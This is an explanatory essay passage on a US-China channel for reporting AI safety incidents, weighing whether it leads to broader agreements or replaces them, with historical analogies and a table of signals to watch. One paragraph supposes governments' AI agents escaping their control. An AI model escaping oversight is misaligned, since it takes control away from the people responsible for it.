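Optimists see the incident channel as a start. In the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, says regular contact between officials could make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who know each other can settle details that two presidents can't, such as what counts as an incident.

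Some earlier agreements grew from modest beginnings. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any gas but provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol two years later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban in August, but the hotline probably didn't lead to the ban, because they had been negotiating over tests since 1958.

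Sceptics think a small agreement can take the place of a larger one, because leaders can announce a success and then face less pressure to do more. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that some officials want the talks to go no further. The Geneva talks of 2024 also began as a promising first step. The channel may fail even at its modest purpose, as China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

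Reporting an incident is also risky, because a government that admits its AI agents have escaped reveals a weakness that a rival might exploit or use as an excuse for sanctions. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about Chernobyl until Swedish scientists had detected the radiation. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention that requires members to report such accidents. A similar legal duty would be a natural next step for AI, and much easier to accept than a cap on training.

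If Washington and Beijing would each accept limits provided the other did too (an assurance game), honest warnings over a hotline could build the trust they need. But a hotline would change very little if each government would be better off ignoring the limits whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma).

Several events would show which side is right:

| Event | If the channel leads to more | If it replaces more |
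|---|---|---|
| **A serious AI incident** | The country responsible reports it quickly, even if it is embarrassing | The other country learns about it from journalists or spies |
| **Talks on testing** | Both governments agree on results that should delay a model's release | They exchange general advice |
| **A very large training run** | Each side gives the other notice | Each side keeps it secret |
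| **A vote on a bill in Congress** | Officials cite the talks as a reason to pass it | Officials cite the talks as a reason to wait |

The US and Chinese leaders will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January, but they have agreed to maintain it. The AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt them. Continuing the talks through such a dispute would be better evidence of a lasting commitment than another friendly summit.
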